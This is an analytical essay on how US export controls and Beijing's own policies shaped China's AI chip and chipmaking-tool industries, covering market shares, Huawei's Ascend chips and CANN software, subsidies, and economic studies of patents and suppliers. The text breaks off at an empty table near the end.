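Chinese suppliers together held 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025. Their share had passed half by July 2026, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026).

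Huang's zero and IDC's 34% probably measure different things. 凤凰网科技's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC did not say which Nvidia products it counted, or whether they included the B200 and B300, which the US bars Nvidia from selling to China. IDC's total may therefore include smuggled chips and weaker graphics cards. Huang is talking about Nvidia's own sales of AI chips, and he has an interest in a low number because he wants Washington to relax the controls.

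Counting money instead of chips gives a result close to Huang's version. The bank Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to sell about $21 billion of AI chips in 2026. Nvidia's licensed sales in China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to October, which would be roughly a tenth of the market if it sold little else there this year. MarketScale reports a similar forecast from Bernstein, which expected Nvidia's share to fall from about 40% in 2025 to 8% by the end of 2026, with Huawei at about 50%. Nvidia's outlook for the quarter to January assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), so zero is about right again for official sales in December 2026.

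IDC's figures also show that Chinese suppliers have not fully replaced Nvidia's lost sales. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped at most 270,000 more. Total shipments stayed at about the 2025 rate. Chinese demand for AI computing was growing fast, but Chinese suppliers couldn't make enough chips to meet it.

### Where the money went

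Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to *Huawei's AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China* on the Financial Times' Chinese site, the original report of this much-quoted forecast. The forecast was based on orders Huawei already had by about 1 May, mostly for the Ascend 950PR, so it is firmer than a guess but isn't a record of sales. The report also says two more factories dedicated to Huawei's chips were due to open later in the year.

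Huawei's Chinese rivals grew just as fast or faster. 中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026) compares three of them over the first nine months of 2026:

| Company | Revenue, January to September 2026 | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Hygon | 14.96 billion yuan | +58% |
| Cambricon | 9.53 billion yuan | +107% |
| MetaX (forecast) | 2.5 to 3.1 billion yuan | +106% to +151% |

Hygon's total includes ordinary server processors, so its AI chip business is smaller than the table suggests.

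Cambricon had the most dramatic rise. Its revenue grew about 44-fold in the first half of 2025, a period when Nvidia had a quarter with no chip sales to China, as Fortune (2025) reported. The increase was so large mainly because Cambricon had sold very little the year before. Still, it went from a loss to a profit of 3.7 billion yuan in nine months of 2026, and only 123 million yuan of that came from one-off government grants.

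Cambricon's research spending also grew, but more slowly than its revenue. According to 寒武纪's *2026年第三季度报告* (2026), the company's quarterly report, it spent 1.23 billion yuan on research and development in those nine months, 45% more than a year earlier. Revenue more than doubled, so research fell from about 18% of revenue to 13%. Revenue rose by 4.9 billion yuan and research spending by 0.38 billion, or only about 8% of the added revenue.

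Much of the money went into securing supply instead. By the end of September, Cambricon's inventory had reached 11.7 billion yuan, more than its revenue for the first nine months of the year, and it had paid suppliers another 3 billion in advance. That may well be sensible in a market where factories and memory are the main constraint, but it differs somewhat from the usual idea of a cycle in which sales fund research and research leads to more sales.

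Cambricon is betting that the captive market will grow much larger. In *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元*, 郑 (2026) reports that the company has set a revenue target of at least 100 billion yuan for 2026 to 2028. To reach it, Cambricon would have to average about 10 billion yuan a quarter over the nine remaining quarters, nearly three times its quarterly record of 3.5 billion.

Customers' complaints have probably mattered more to Huawei than their money. The company spent about 180 billion yuan on research in 2024, more than twice what it expects to earn from AI chips in 2026, so it could have funded its Ascend chips from its phone and network businesses. But it needed customers to learn how other companies' software failed on those chips.

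Nvidia has kept growing without China. It reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter to October 2026, and about ten days of that equals Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for the whole year. A protected Chinese company can improve quickly and still fall further behind a leader with that much more to spend.

### Which government closed the market

If Nvidia's absence helped Chinese chipmakers, the US can take credit only for the part that it caused. American controls kept out Nvidia's best chips throughout, but Beijing kept out many of the others:

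| Nvidia product | When | Who kept it out of mainland China |
|---|---|---|
| A100, H100 and newer top chips such as the B200 | From October 2022, or from launch | US |
| H20 | April to August 2025 | US |
| H20 | From August 2025 | Mostly Beijing, which urged companies not to buy it |
| H200 | Until December 2025 | US |
| H200 | 2026 | Mostly Beijing, through customs |
| RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card | From about May 2026 | Beijing |

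For a few months in 2026, no company could obey both the Chinese and American rules on Nvidia's chips. FT中文网 reports that Beijing had told technology companies to support domestic producers and use Nvidia's chips only abroad. But American regulators required Chinese customers to use their licensed chips only in China. As a result, no H200s cleared customs.

Beijing relaxed its position slightly in August. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent were about 10,000 chips each. The US had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted the rest kept outside the mainland to help domestic chipmakers. The companies could send the remaining chips to Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

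About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November, more than all the AI chips Huawei shipped in the first half of the year, and each is more powerful than Huawei's best chip. So in 2026 Beijing was keeping out a large amount of computing power that the US had agreed to sell.

Officials applied the block unevenly. They told companies they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prefer Chinese chips for inference (running a trained model), according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). This is cleverer than a simple ban because it reserves the work that Chinese chips do reasonably well for local suppliers, and lets in some Nvidia chips for the work that Chinese chips do badly.

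American policy probably still influenced Beijing's choice. The US cut Huawei off from TSMC, then banned, permitted and taxed Nvidia's weaker chips, so Beijing has good reason to doubt that shipments will continue. Chinese companies also take a risk if they rely entirely on a supplier that Washington could block again. Even when they can buy an H200, it makes sense to get some software running on Ascend. Morgan Stanley analysts quoted by FT中文网 expect the controls to make local supply "a long-duration feature" of the Chinese market, and forecast that Chinese companies will supply 86% of that market by 2030.

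### What buyers did when they could get Nvidia

Chinese companies have generally chosen Nvidia when they were free to. According to Blablová and Rahman, Nvidia delivered about a million H20 chips to China in 2024, when the H20 was legal, while Huawei produced 200,000 chips. Patel and colleagues estimate Huawei's output at 507,000, which is still only about half of Nvidia's deliveries. Chinese companies bought this many H20s even though Nvidia had deliberately weakened the chip.

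ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were still choosing Nvidia in 2026. AsiaOne reports that they had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that the US allows, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. That is nearly three times Huawei's forecast AI chip revenue for the year. The cards may not all be delivered, though, and Beijing has already banned one Nvidia graphics card.

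Prices on the unofficial market also indicate what buyers want. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. That is more than 750,000 yuan per chip, including its share of the server. Blablová and Rahman give a price of 120,000 yuan for an Ascend 910B on its own. H200 buyers were therefore paying about six times as much for 2.6 times the computing power. The comparison is crude, because the prices are from different years and a few desperate buyers can push up the price of a scarce product. But some of the extra money probably paid for Nvidia's memory and software, which the computing figure leaves out.

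These companies were also ordering Ascend chips in large numbers. They seem to have wanted any AI chip they could get, and Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese factories could barely keep up with Huawei's orders. This makes it less likely that Huawei needed Beijing's block to find customers in 2026. If Huawei could already sell everything it made, it might have lost few sales had Beijing let in 600,000 H200s, and China's AI developers would have had far more computing power.

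Beijing's block on Nvidia chips arguably affects what customers expect as well as what they buy this year. Moving software to a new chip is expensive, and a company that expects to get Nvidia chips next year will put it off. By making Nvidia's supply unreliable, Beijing gives engineers a reason to do the work now, so that Huawei still has customers when chips are no longer scarce.

### CANN and CUDA

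Software is the best place to see whether Huawei has learned from its customers, because Huawei can fix software faults without building a new factory. AI developers mostly write their models in general frameworks such as PyTorch. When a model runs, the framework breaks it into standard operations, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, and calls a small program that performs each one efficiently on the chip being used. Nvidia provides these programs, and the tools for writing new ones, through its CUDA software. Huawei's equivalent is CANN.

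A model written for Nvidia chips may use an operation that CANN lacks or performs slowly. Engineers then have to write a replacement, check that it gives the same answers and tune it. CUDA has accumulated these programs, along with documentation and user advice, since 2007. Huawei introduced CANN in 2019, and Blablová and Rahman report that developers said it was unstable, crashed often and was poorly documented.

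Huawei responded by sending teams of engineers to big customers, including Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek, to move their training code to CANN and keep it running. This is learning by using, and Huawei would have had far fewer chances to do it if those customers could have bought all the Nvidia chips they wanted. But sending engineers is slow and expensive, and Huawei may not have a team to send when a smaller company finds a bug.

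By May 2026 CANN had improved, but customers still complained that it was hard to use and greatly raised their operating costs, according to FT中文网. Developers said the gap with CUDA was still significant. Seven years is long enough to expect some improvement, so this is a fairly modest result.

Training a model is a much harder test for chips than running one, which is called inference. A large training run spreads a single calculation across thousands of chips for weeks. The chips constantly exchange results, so a failure in one can stop them all. They must also store far more intermediate results than for inference, and researchers keep changing the code. Inference needs fewer chips for each copy of the model, and the model stays the same, so once engineers get it working they can use it millions of times.

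Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware. Most of that period came before the market closed, so the figure is a starting point for judging later progress. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips was iFlytek's Spark 3.5, in January 2024.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that became famous for its R1 model in January 2025, then tried to move its training to Huawei's Ascend chips. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend chips for R1's successor. The training runs kept failing, even after Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and used Ascend for inference, and the problems delayed the new model.

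DeepSeek's engineers are among China's best at getting performance out of limited hardware, and Huawei had every reason to give them its best help. If the two companies could not complete a large training run on Ascend in 2025, most others had little chance.

The next attempt was less ambitious and went better. In April 2026 DeepSeek released its V4 model and said it had used Huawei's 950PR chip in developing it. People familiar with the project told the Financial Times that DeepSeek had still done most of the training on Nvidia chips. The cooperation mattered mainly for inference, the 950PR's intended use.

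But in inference, a single success can bring in many customers. DeepSeek publishes its models for others to run, so once V4 worked well on Ascend, every company that wanted to offer V4 had a reason to consider Huawei's chips. The Deep Dive's *Huawei Eyes $12 Billion in AI Chip Revenue* says that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent placed large orders for the 950PR after the release. Huawei had started mass-producing the chip the month before, so some of those orders would probably have come without V4.

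### The toolmakers

Chinese toolmakers had an even harder time finding their first customers, because a bad etching machine can ruin every wafer that goes through it, while a bad AI chip slows down one server. Foundries therefore prefer machines that other foundries already use. But a toolmaker can hardly prove its machine works without running it on a real production line.

A former employee of Naura, China's largest toolmaker, told Reuters in December 2025 that SMIC and other Chinese foundries preferred American equipment and hardly gave local companies a chance until export controls left the foundries no choice. This is only one person's account, but it describes almost exactly what Xu was thanking the US for.

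As with AI chips, Beijing added its own rule. According to the same Reuters report, officials were telling chipmakers to show that at least half the equipment in any new production capacity would be Chinese, or risk having their plans rejected. China had not published the rule, and officials relaxed it for advanced production lines where no suitable Chinese machine existed. The rule therefore matters most in factories using older processes, where Beijing closed the market more than Washington did, because those factories could often still buy foreign tools legally.

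Naura's revenue rose about 35% in 2024, to nearly 30 billion yuan, and about 30% in the first half of 2025. AMEC, best known for etching machines, grew about 45% and 44% over the same periods. SiCarrier, a much younger company with close ties to Huawei, showed some 30 tools at a Shanghai trade fair in March 2025, though tools shown at a trade fair may be years from reliable use in a factory.

AMEC fits Xu's story less well than Naura does. It was already selling etching machines to TSMC before the October 2022 controls, in competition with the best foreign companies. In 2015 the US lifted its export control on such machines because China could make comparable ones. AMEC had become good at etching while the market was still open, and the closed market then made it bigger.

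Chinese suppliers now do best in cleaning machines and machines that strip off the light-sensitive film after printing. Analysts estimate that these suppliers meet about half of China's needs in those areas. They have also made progress in etching and in depositing thin layers of material. Foreign companies still dominate lithography and the machines that coat wafers for it, as well as ion implantation (which alters the silicon's electrical properties), inspection and measurement.

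Inspection machines may be slow to improve because customers have trouble spotting their faults. A foundry soon notices when a cleaning machine leaves dirt on its wafers. But if an inspection machine misses a defect, the foundry may find out only weeks later, when the finished chips fail, unless it has a better inspection machine to check against. The best ones come from KLA, an American company, and the US controls its sales to China's advanced factories.

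## Would it have happened anyway? Earlier plans, public money and studies of firms

The main objection to Xu's claim is that China was trying to build its own chip industry long before the US restricted Huawei. Beijing set targets and raised a national chip fund in 2014, five years before Huawei went on the Entity List, and Huawei had been preparing to lose American technology since about 2012. If those efforts would have produced the same result without sanctions, Xu should have thanked the Chinese government instead of the United States.

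### China's plans before the restrictions

In June 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines for the chip industry with targets for 2015, 2020 and 2030. That September the government set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. It had 138.7 billion yuan (about $22 billion) from the finance ministry, a state bank and state companies such as China Tobacco. The fund buys shares in chip companies instead of giving them grants, and about two-thirds of its money went into manufacturing. In May 2015 a broader industrial plan, Made in China 2025, added goals for how much China should make for itself.

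| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Chip industry revenue above 350 billion yuan in 2015 | Met (about 361 billion) |
| Revenue growth above 20% a year until 2020 | Roughly met up to 2019 |
| Mass production at 14 or 16 nanometres by 2020 | Met in late 2019, in small volumes |
| 40% of core components and key materials made in China by 2020, and 70% by 2025 | Far off for chips in 2019 |

China met the targets it could reach fairly directly by spending money. SMIC started volume production at 14 nanometres a year early, although the process brought in only about 1% of the company's revenue that quarter. YMTC, a memory company founded in 2016 with help from the fund, was mass-producing flash memory by 2019.

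Self-sufficiency was another matter. The market research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China made about 16% of the chips the country bought in 2019. Many of those factories belonged to foreign companies such as Samsung and SK Hynix, and Chinese companies supplied only about 6%. (The 40% goal covered components and materials in general, but people often apply it to chips.)

The growth and the 14-nanometre process could be cited against Xu's view, since both came before the US cut off TSMC. But those who agree with Xu could cite the 6% and ask why five years of public money had not achieved more.

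### What Huawei did from 2012

In October 2012 the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives published a report that advised American phone companies not to buy from Huawei. ITIF treats this as the moment Huawei began preparing for restrictions. By then Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon had already developed at least 120 chip designs. In 2015 Huawei released a simple operating system for connected devices, parts of which it later used in HarmonyOS, its replacement for Google's Android. The same year it formed a joint venture with SMIC, the American chip designer Qualcomm and the Belgian research centre imec to develop SMIC's 14-nanometre process. That process, developed with American and European help, let China meet its 2020 target.

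In 2019, shortly before the US put Huawei on the Entity List, the company also launched an investment firm called Hubble to buy stakes in Chinese chip startups. Until then, Huawei had generally avoided investing in other companies.

Huawei's research budget grew much faster before the restrictions than after them. According to its annual reports, the budget rose from about 31 billion yuan in 2013 to 102 billion in 2018, an average increase of 27% a year. From 2018 to 2024 it grew by about 10% a year, reaching 180 billion yuan (about $25 billion), one of the largest research budgets of any company.

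ITIF puts more weight on another measure, research spending as a share of revenue, which averaged 20% from 2019 to 2023. It says the restrictions forced Huawei to raise this share. That is partly true, but the biggest jump, from about 16% in 2020 to 22% in 2021, came mainly from a fall in revenue. The research budget hardly changed (142 billion yuan, then 143 billion), while revenue fell by nearly 30% because Huawei had sold Honor and could no longer get enough chips for its phones.

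The restrictions may have changed what Huawei's engineers worked on more than how much the company spent on them. Huawei added more than 17,000 research staff between 2019 and 2024, according to ITIF, but it doesn't publish which projects they joined. Redesigning 4,000 circuit boards takes many engineers who could otherwise have worked on new products.

Huawei's early preparation is also difficult to use as an argument against Xu, because the 2012 report may have prompted it. If it did, American pressure was already having an effect seven years before the Entity List, and an account of what would have happened without that pressure has to start in 2012. But Apple and Samsung also design their own phone chips, and the US never threatened to cut them off. Huawei had ordinary commercial reasons to do the same. ITIF leaves open whether Huawei's research spending before 2019 was a hedge against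 restrictions or part of its expansion abroad.

### Public money after 2019

The Chinese government was supporting Huawei well before 2019. ITIF puts the total up to that year at $75 billion, including $46.3 billion in credit facilities, $25 billion in tax breaks and $1.6 billion in grants. This total overstates how much Huawei was given, because loans have to be repaid. Still, Ren once said that Huawei would no longer exist without the policies that had protected it from foreign competitors.

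After 2019 the support grew and focused more directly on chips. ITIF reports that the central government and the city of Shenzhen have given Huawei more than 215 billion yuan (about $30 billion) to buy two chip plants and build at least three more. That one company's support is about one and a half times the first Big Fund. The ordinary grants in Huawei's accounts are much smaller, at roughly 6.5 billion yuan in 2022, or 4% of that year's research budget.

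Other support reached Huawei indirectly. State-backed investors joined the group that bought Honor for 100 billion yuan in 2020, which gave Huawei cash when it badly needed it. China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, chose Huawei for 60% of its 5G station contracts in 2021. Since 2023, chip companies have been able to deduct up to 220% of their research spending from taxable profit. At the 15% tax rate for high-tech companies, the extra 120% deduction can save a company 18 yuan in tax for every 100 yuan it spends on research.

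Also in 2023, the government picked Huawei, SMIC and the toolmakers Naura and AMEC for additional support without requiring them to meet performance targets, which gives them less reason to improve.

The money now supports a network of suppliers. According to American Affairs, a US policy journal, Huawei is at the centre of roughly 2,000 companies across the chip supply chain and about 30 organisations working on advanced lithography. Hubble has invested in at least 100 startups, including makers of laser parts and of the light-sensitive chemicals that foundries need to print circuits.

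The dates of the national funds offer a little evidence about how much of this money Beijing would have spent without the restrictions. The second Big Fund opened with 204 billion yuan in October 2019, five months after Huawei's listing, but Bloomberg had reported in March 2018 that China was planning a second fund of up to 200 billion yuan. Beijing had apparently settled on roughly that amount more than a year before the US acted against Huawei.

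Sanctions are more likely to have influenced the third fund. It opened in May 2024, a year and a half after the US restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to all of China, and at 344 billion yuan it is slightly larger than the first two funds combined. China would probably have raised a third fund anyway, but perhaps a smaller one.

### Lu Feng's answer to the objection

The objection assumes that China's earlier plans were working. Lu Feng, a professor at Peking University, argued around the end of 2022 in *Faced with Technology Decoupling by the United States* that they were not, because Chinese companies hardly bought from one another, even though China had companies at nearly every stage of chipmaking.

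Lu gives examples from each stage. About ten years earlier, most of SMIC's orders came from abroad because Chinese chip designers thought its technology was too old, and HiSilicon ordered from TSMC. Chinese foundries bought foreign machines, so AMEC had to sell its etching machines in Taiwan before it could build a business. Each choice was sensible because the foreign product was better. But together these choices left SMIC with no demanding Chinese customers and AMEC with no Chinese production line on which to improve its machines. According to Lu, Chinese companies started ordering from Chinese suppliers only after the US restricted them.

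Government money had not fixed this. According to Lu, state projects since the 1980s imported production lines without developing the skills to improve them. Later programmes paid universities and research institutes to match particular foreign technologies, one at a time. Lu thinks the chip industry received at least as much state support as the electric vehicle industry, in which China came to lead the world, but remained "as lacking in cohesion as scattered sand".

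This is a much better defence of Xu's claim than the idea that pressure makes people clever. A subsidy could help AMEC develop a machine, but it couldn't easily make SMIC prefer that machine to one from the American company Lam Research. The restrictions did that without a subsidy. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly argues that the controls made China's effort more unified and urgent.

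However, Lu did not think the restrictions were enough. A foundry that fills its production line with untested Chinese machines could lose more money than it can afford, so Lu wanted a powerful central body to coordinate the companies and cover the risk. The first goal would be a 28-nanometre production line with no foreign equipment, although SMIC could already make much more advanced chips with imported machines. In this account, the restrictions gave companies a reason to cooperate, but the companies still needed state money to do it.

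Lu also mentions, though Xu does not, that SMIC was reluctant to take Huawei's orders because it feared losing more American technology and equipment. So at first the restrictions also discouraged Chinese companies from supplying one another. SMIC evidently overcame its reluctance, since it was making the Kirin 9000s by 2023. It may have felt it had less to lose after October 2022, when the US cut off its access to advanced tools anyway.

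Lu's examples are persuasive but hand-picked, and Lu was campaigning for a policy. They show that Chinese companies preferred foreign suppliers before the restrictions, but we can't infer from them how quickly that preference would have faded as Chinese products improved, as it did for phones and electric cars without any American ban.

### Why before and after is the wrong comparison

Most popular arguments for Xu's claim compare China's chip industry before the restrictions with the same industry now. The trouble is that the subsidies grew over the same years. An example with invented numbers shows how far wrong this can go. Suppose three groups of Chinese companies each sold 100 units a year before the restrictions:

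| Group | Sales before | Sales after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new subsidies, no restrictions | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| New subsidies only | 100 | 160 | +60 |
| New subsidies and US restrictions | 100 | 170 | +70 |

Of the 70 units of growth in the last row, 30 came from a growing market, which helped every company, 30 from the subsidies, and 10 from the restrictions. Someone who looks only at that row will credit the restrictions with all 70.

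Economists try to avoid this mistake with a method called difference-in-differences. They subtract the growth of a comparison group from the growth of the restricted group:

effect = (restricted after − restricted before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

The effect depends heavily on the comparison group. It is 70 − 30 = 40 against the unsubsidised companies in the first row and 70 − 60 = 10 against the subsidised ones in the second.

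In China the second row is nearly empty, because Washington restricts the companies it considers most advanced or most useful to the military, and Beijing subsidises many of the same ones, such as Huawei and SMIC, for the same reasons. If Beijing raised its subsidies because of the restrictions, part of the subsidy's 30 units is due to the restrictions. Xu could reasonably claim between 10 and 40.

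*Technological Decoupling?*, a 2024 World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, found that companies the US later restricted were already filing notably more patents than others between 2006 and 2017. Researchers can allow for this by comparing each one with an unrestricted company that had a similar record, but no other Chinese company in 2019 was much like Huawei.

National figures are no easier to interpret. According to the China Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's revenue grew by about 20% a year from 2014 to 2019 and about 17% a year from 2019 to 2022. The slower growth doesn't show that the restrictions held the industry back, because the total includes foreign-owned factories in China and the later years include a pandemic and a worldwide chip shortage. But the figures do weaken the case that the restrictions caused a surge, since revenue was growing at least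 as fast before them.

### Who supplies the restricted companies now

Lu's claim that restricted companies turned to Chinese suppliers is easier to test than Xu's broader one. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, matched US export control lists with a commercial database of who supplies whom. It identified 92 restricted Chinese entities in the database and tracked business relationships up to the third quarter of 2023. Most of the paper is about the cost to American suppliers, but the last part compares the restricted Chinese companies with unrestricted ones from three years before the restrictions to three years after.

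The restricted companies ended more relationships with American suppliers and started more with Chinese ones. The total number of suppliers per company did not change significantly, so Chinese suppliers largely replaced American ones. The restricted companies and the comparison group had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes it less likely that the shift was already under way.

This supports Lu quite well, with the important qualification that suppliers outside the US and China also gained revenue after a Chinese customer came under US restrictions. The effect was stronger for companies in countries allied with the US. Chinese chipmakers, for instance, bought more lithography machines from ASML until the Dutch government restricted those too. Some of the business that American companies lost went to companies in the Netherlands and Japan instead of China.

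Crosignani and colleagues count relationships, not the value of the orders or the quality of the goods. A Chinese supplier of screws counts as much as a supplier of etching machines. The database also relies on public sources such as company filings and news reports, so it will miss suppliers that don't disclose their work for Huawei.

Their results for American companies also reveal a problem with other studies that compare restricted and unrestricted Chinese companies. After the US restricted one of their Chinese customers, American suppliers also pulled back from Chinese customers that were not on any list, ending 50% to 75% more relationships with them and starting 60% to 68% fewer new ones. The "unrestricted" companies that economists use for comparison had therefore lost some American suppliers too. If losing suppliers changes how a company behaves, comparing the two groups will understate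 that change.

### Patents and research spending

Studies disagree about whether restrictions reduced or increased innovation at the restricted companies themselves. Cao and colleagues find that being on the Entity List reduced these companies' patents. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (Liu, Ruan and Zheng), presented at a 2025 conference, finds that it increased them. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2026), a summary of their 2024 *Management Science* article, reports lower profits and less innovation. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) finds a large increase in innovation after an earlier American rule, from 2007.

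| Study | US measure | Effect on restricted companies | Effect on suppliers or "upstream" fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | 2007 rule on goods with military uses | Patents +41%, research spending +49% | Patents related to restricted goods +361% |
| Liu, Ruan and Zheng | Entity List | Patents and research spending up | Profits, patents and research spending up |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List, companies added 2013–2019 | Patents −10% | Patents up modestly |
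| Han and colleagues | Entity List | Profits and innovation down | Productivity and original research up |

The last column is much more consistent than the third. Whatever happened to the restricted companies, the studies agree that innovation rose among those further up the chain, whose products or ideas the restricted companies use. It is somewhat reassuring that they reach this result with different definitions of "upstream". Liu, Liu and colleagues use tax invoices to identify suppliers, while Cao and colleagues and Han and colleagues use patent citations and count a field as upstream if the restricted field draws on its inventions.

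In 2006 the US proposed controls on 77 categories of goods that China's military might use, then dropped 18 of them after a review. Liu, Liu and colleagues used data up to 2013 to compare Chinese companies that had imported goods in the 59 controlled categories with companies that had imported only goods in the 18 dropped ones. Imports of the controlled goods from the US fell by about 90%. Imports of those goods from the whole world fell by 55%, so other countries replaced only part of the loss.

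The affected companies' sales were also about 3% lower than they would otherwise have been. Lower sales alongside more invention are roughly what one would expect of companies forced to develop something they used to buy.

The increase among suppliers was real, but "more than quadrupled" makes it sound larger than it was. Suppliers gained 0.07 relevant patents per company per year, so the starting point must have been about 0.02. For every hundred suppliers, that is a rise from roughly two patents a year to nine.

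Some of the other results are also less certain. When the researchers matched companies more closely on size, growth and past research, the increase in patents remained, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. Another method, which needed complete records for every company and so used a smaller sample, gave similar estimates, but many were no longer significant.

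Officials in the 2006 review kept the goods that mattered most to China's military, so the selection was not random either. Beijing launched a 15-year science plan the same year. If the plan favoured the same technologies, the study could be measuring the effect of Chinese subsidies. Its checks account for state ownership, market concentration and tariffs, but these would capture such subsidies only partly.

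Cao and colleagues studied restrictions closer to the ones Xu was talking about. They identified 182 companies on the Entity List among about 28,000 Chinese companies that patent regularly, and compared those added from 2013 onwards with companies in the same sector that had similar patent records. The listed companies' patents fell by 9.9%, and by 14.0% after adjusting for how often later patents cited them.

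The fall came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Restricted companies without such partners filed more patents overall. This may explain part of the disagreement between studies. Losing a research partner makes a company less inventive, while losing only a parts supplier forces it to invent a replacement, so the average depends on which kind of company dominates the sample. Companies with the largest stocks of patents also suffered less, a result that a January 2025 revision of the paper repeats. Huawei had both American researchers and a huge patent portfolio, so it is hard to say what these findings imply for it.

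The study's dates are a more serious limitation. It covers companies the US restricted by 2019 and their patents up to 2021. SMIC, which went on the list in December 2020, is not in the restricted group, and the data end before the controls of October 2022. A company can lose its American partners in a week but may need five years to develop a substitute, so a study that stops after two years will probably show more of the damage than of the recovery.

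The more favourable study, by Liu, Ruan and Zheng, is a January 2025 draft that they call very preliminary. They report more patents and research spending among restricted companies, and also among unrestricted ones that had imported the same goods from the US. They also find that in the five trading days before and after the US restricted a company, shares in its Chinese suppliers did unusually well and shares in its American suppliers did badly. Investors seem to have expected Chinese suppliers to take over the orders, but they may equally have expected Beijing to step in with money.

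Xu's claim is hard to test with any of these methods because it was about a whole industry. Cao and colleagues compare companies within the same sector and year, which removes the effect of a subsidy that the whole sector receives. But if the restrictions made every Chinese toolmaker more determined, whether or not it was on the list, the comparison removes that effect too. They tried to get round this by comparing restricted fields of technology with others, and found a modest fall in patents among companies in the restricted fields.

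### What a patent can't tell us

Economists often use patents because they are public and easy to count, but they are a poor guide to whether a country can make chips. For years Chinese officials gave companies subsidies and targets for patents, so companies filed a lot of them. Still, *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) finds that investors value the AI patents of companies listed on China's stock markets, although less on average than American ones. This may not be true for unlisted companies.

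Where a company files also matters. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) finds that Chinese applications to foreign patent offices fell in the fields that US restrictions hit, by as much as 40% in some estimates. The paper attributes this to a shrinking American market for Chinese technology companies. Those that depended on that market had less reason to innovate, so they filed fewer patents everywhere abroad. Tariffs rose at about the same time, and *The Impact of the US–China Trade War on Chinese Innovation* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) finds that greater exposure to American tariffs reduced Chinese patent filings. A study that attributes the effect of tariffs to export controls will overstate the damage the controls did to innovation.

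Even a good patent does not mean that a company can manufacture chips reliably. SMIC's main problem with AI chips is yield, which engineers improve through thousands of small adjustments that they mostly keep secret. A foundry could file hundreds of patents and still throw away most of its large dies, or raise its yield from 35% to 60% without filing any. None of the studies here measures yield, cost or chip performance, so they cannot show whether the restrictions made Chinese chips better.

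One result from Han and colleagues bears on whether public money alone would have been enough. They studied China's Strategic Emerging Industries initiative, an earlier programme of state support for favoured high-tech sectors. Companies in those sectors gained cash and stock-market value, but the quality of their innovation and their productivity did not measurably improve, and they became more closely tied to American technology. The programme covered many industries besides chips, so this is only indirect evidence about SMIC or Naura. But it matches Lu's complaint that subsidised Chinese companies kept relying on foreign technology for as long as they could get it.

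## What Huawei still cannot make: memory, lithography and the gap with Nvidia

Comparing how much AI computing power Huawei and Nvidia produce tests the second half of Xu's claim more directly than counting patents or suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei makes about a quarter as many AI chips, and each has about a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip. It makes so few mainly because it is short of memory, and its chips are less powerful largely because its foundry has no EUV machines.

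### How Epoch AI arrives at 4%

A simple count of chips would make the gap look too small, so Epoch AI converts every chip into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do as many operations per second. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and Huawei's Ascend 950 can do about 1,000 trillion, so the 950 counts as roughly half an H100. The older 910C can't work directly with 8-bit numbers, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 on 16-bit numbers and counts it as about 0.76 of an H100.

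To estimate how many chips Huawei can make, Epoch AI works out how much memory it can get from each source and divides by the amount each chip needs. In this table, the last two columns are a rough calculation:

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese, slower than HBM | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 0.76 | 330,000 |
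| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |

The total is about 870,000, close to Epoch AI's own figure of 880,000. Over 40% of it depends on foreign HBM.

For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts from the company's share of the world's HBM, which it puts at 52%. It gets 5.9 million chips, mostly from the Blackwell Ultra and Rubin generations, with a combined 23 million H100-equivalents. The gap then splits into two parts:

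| | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
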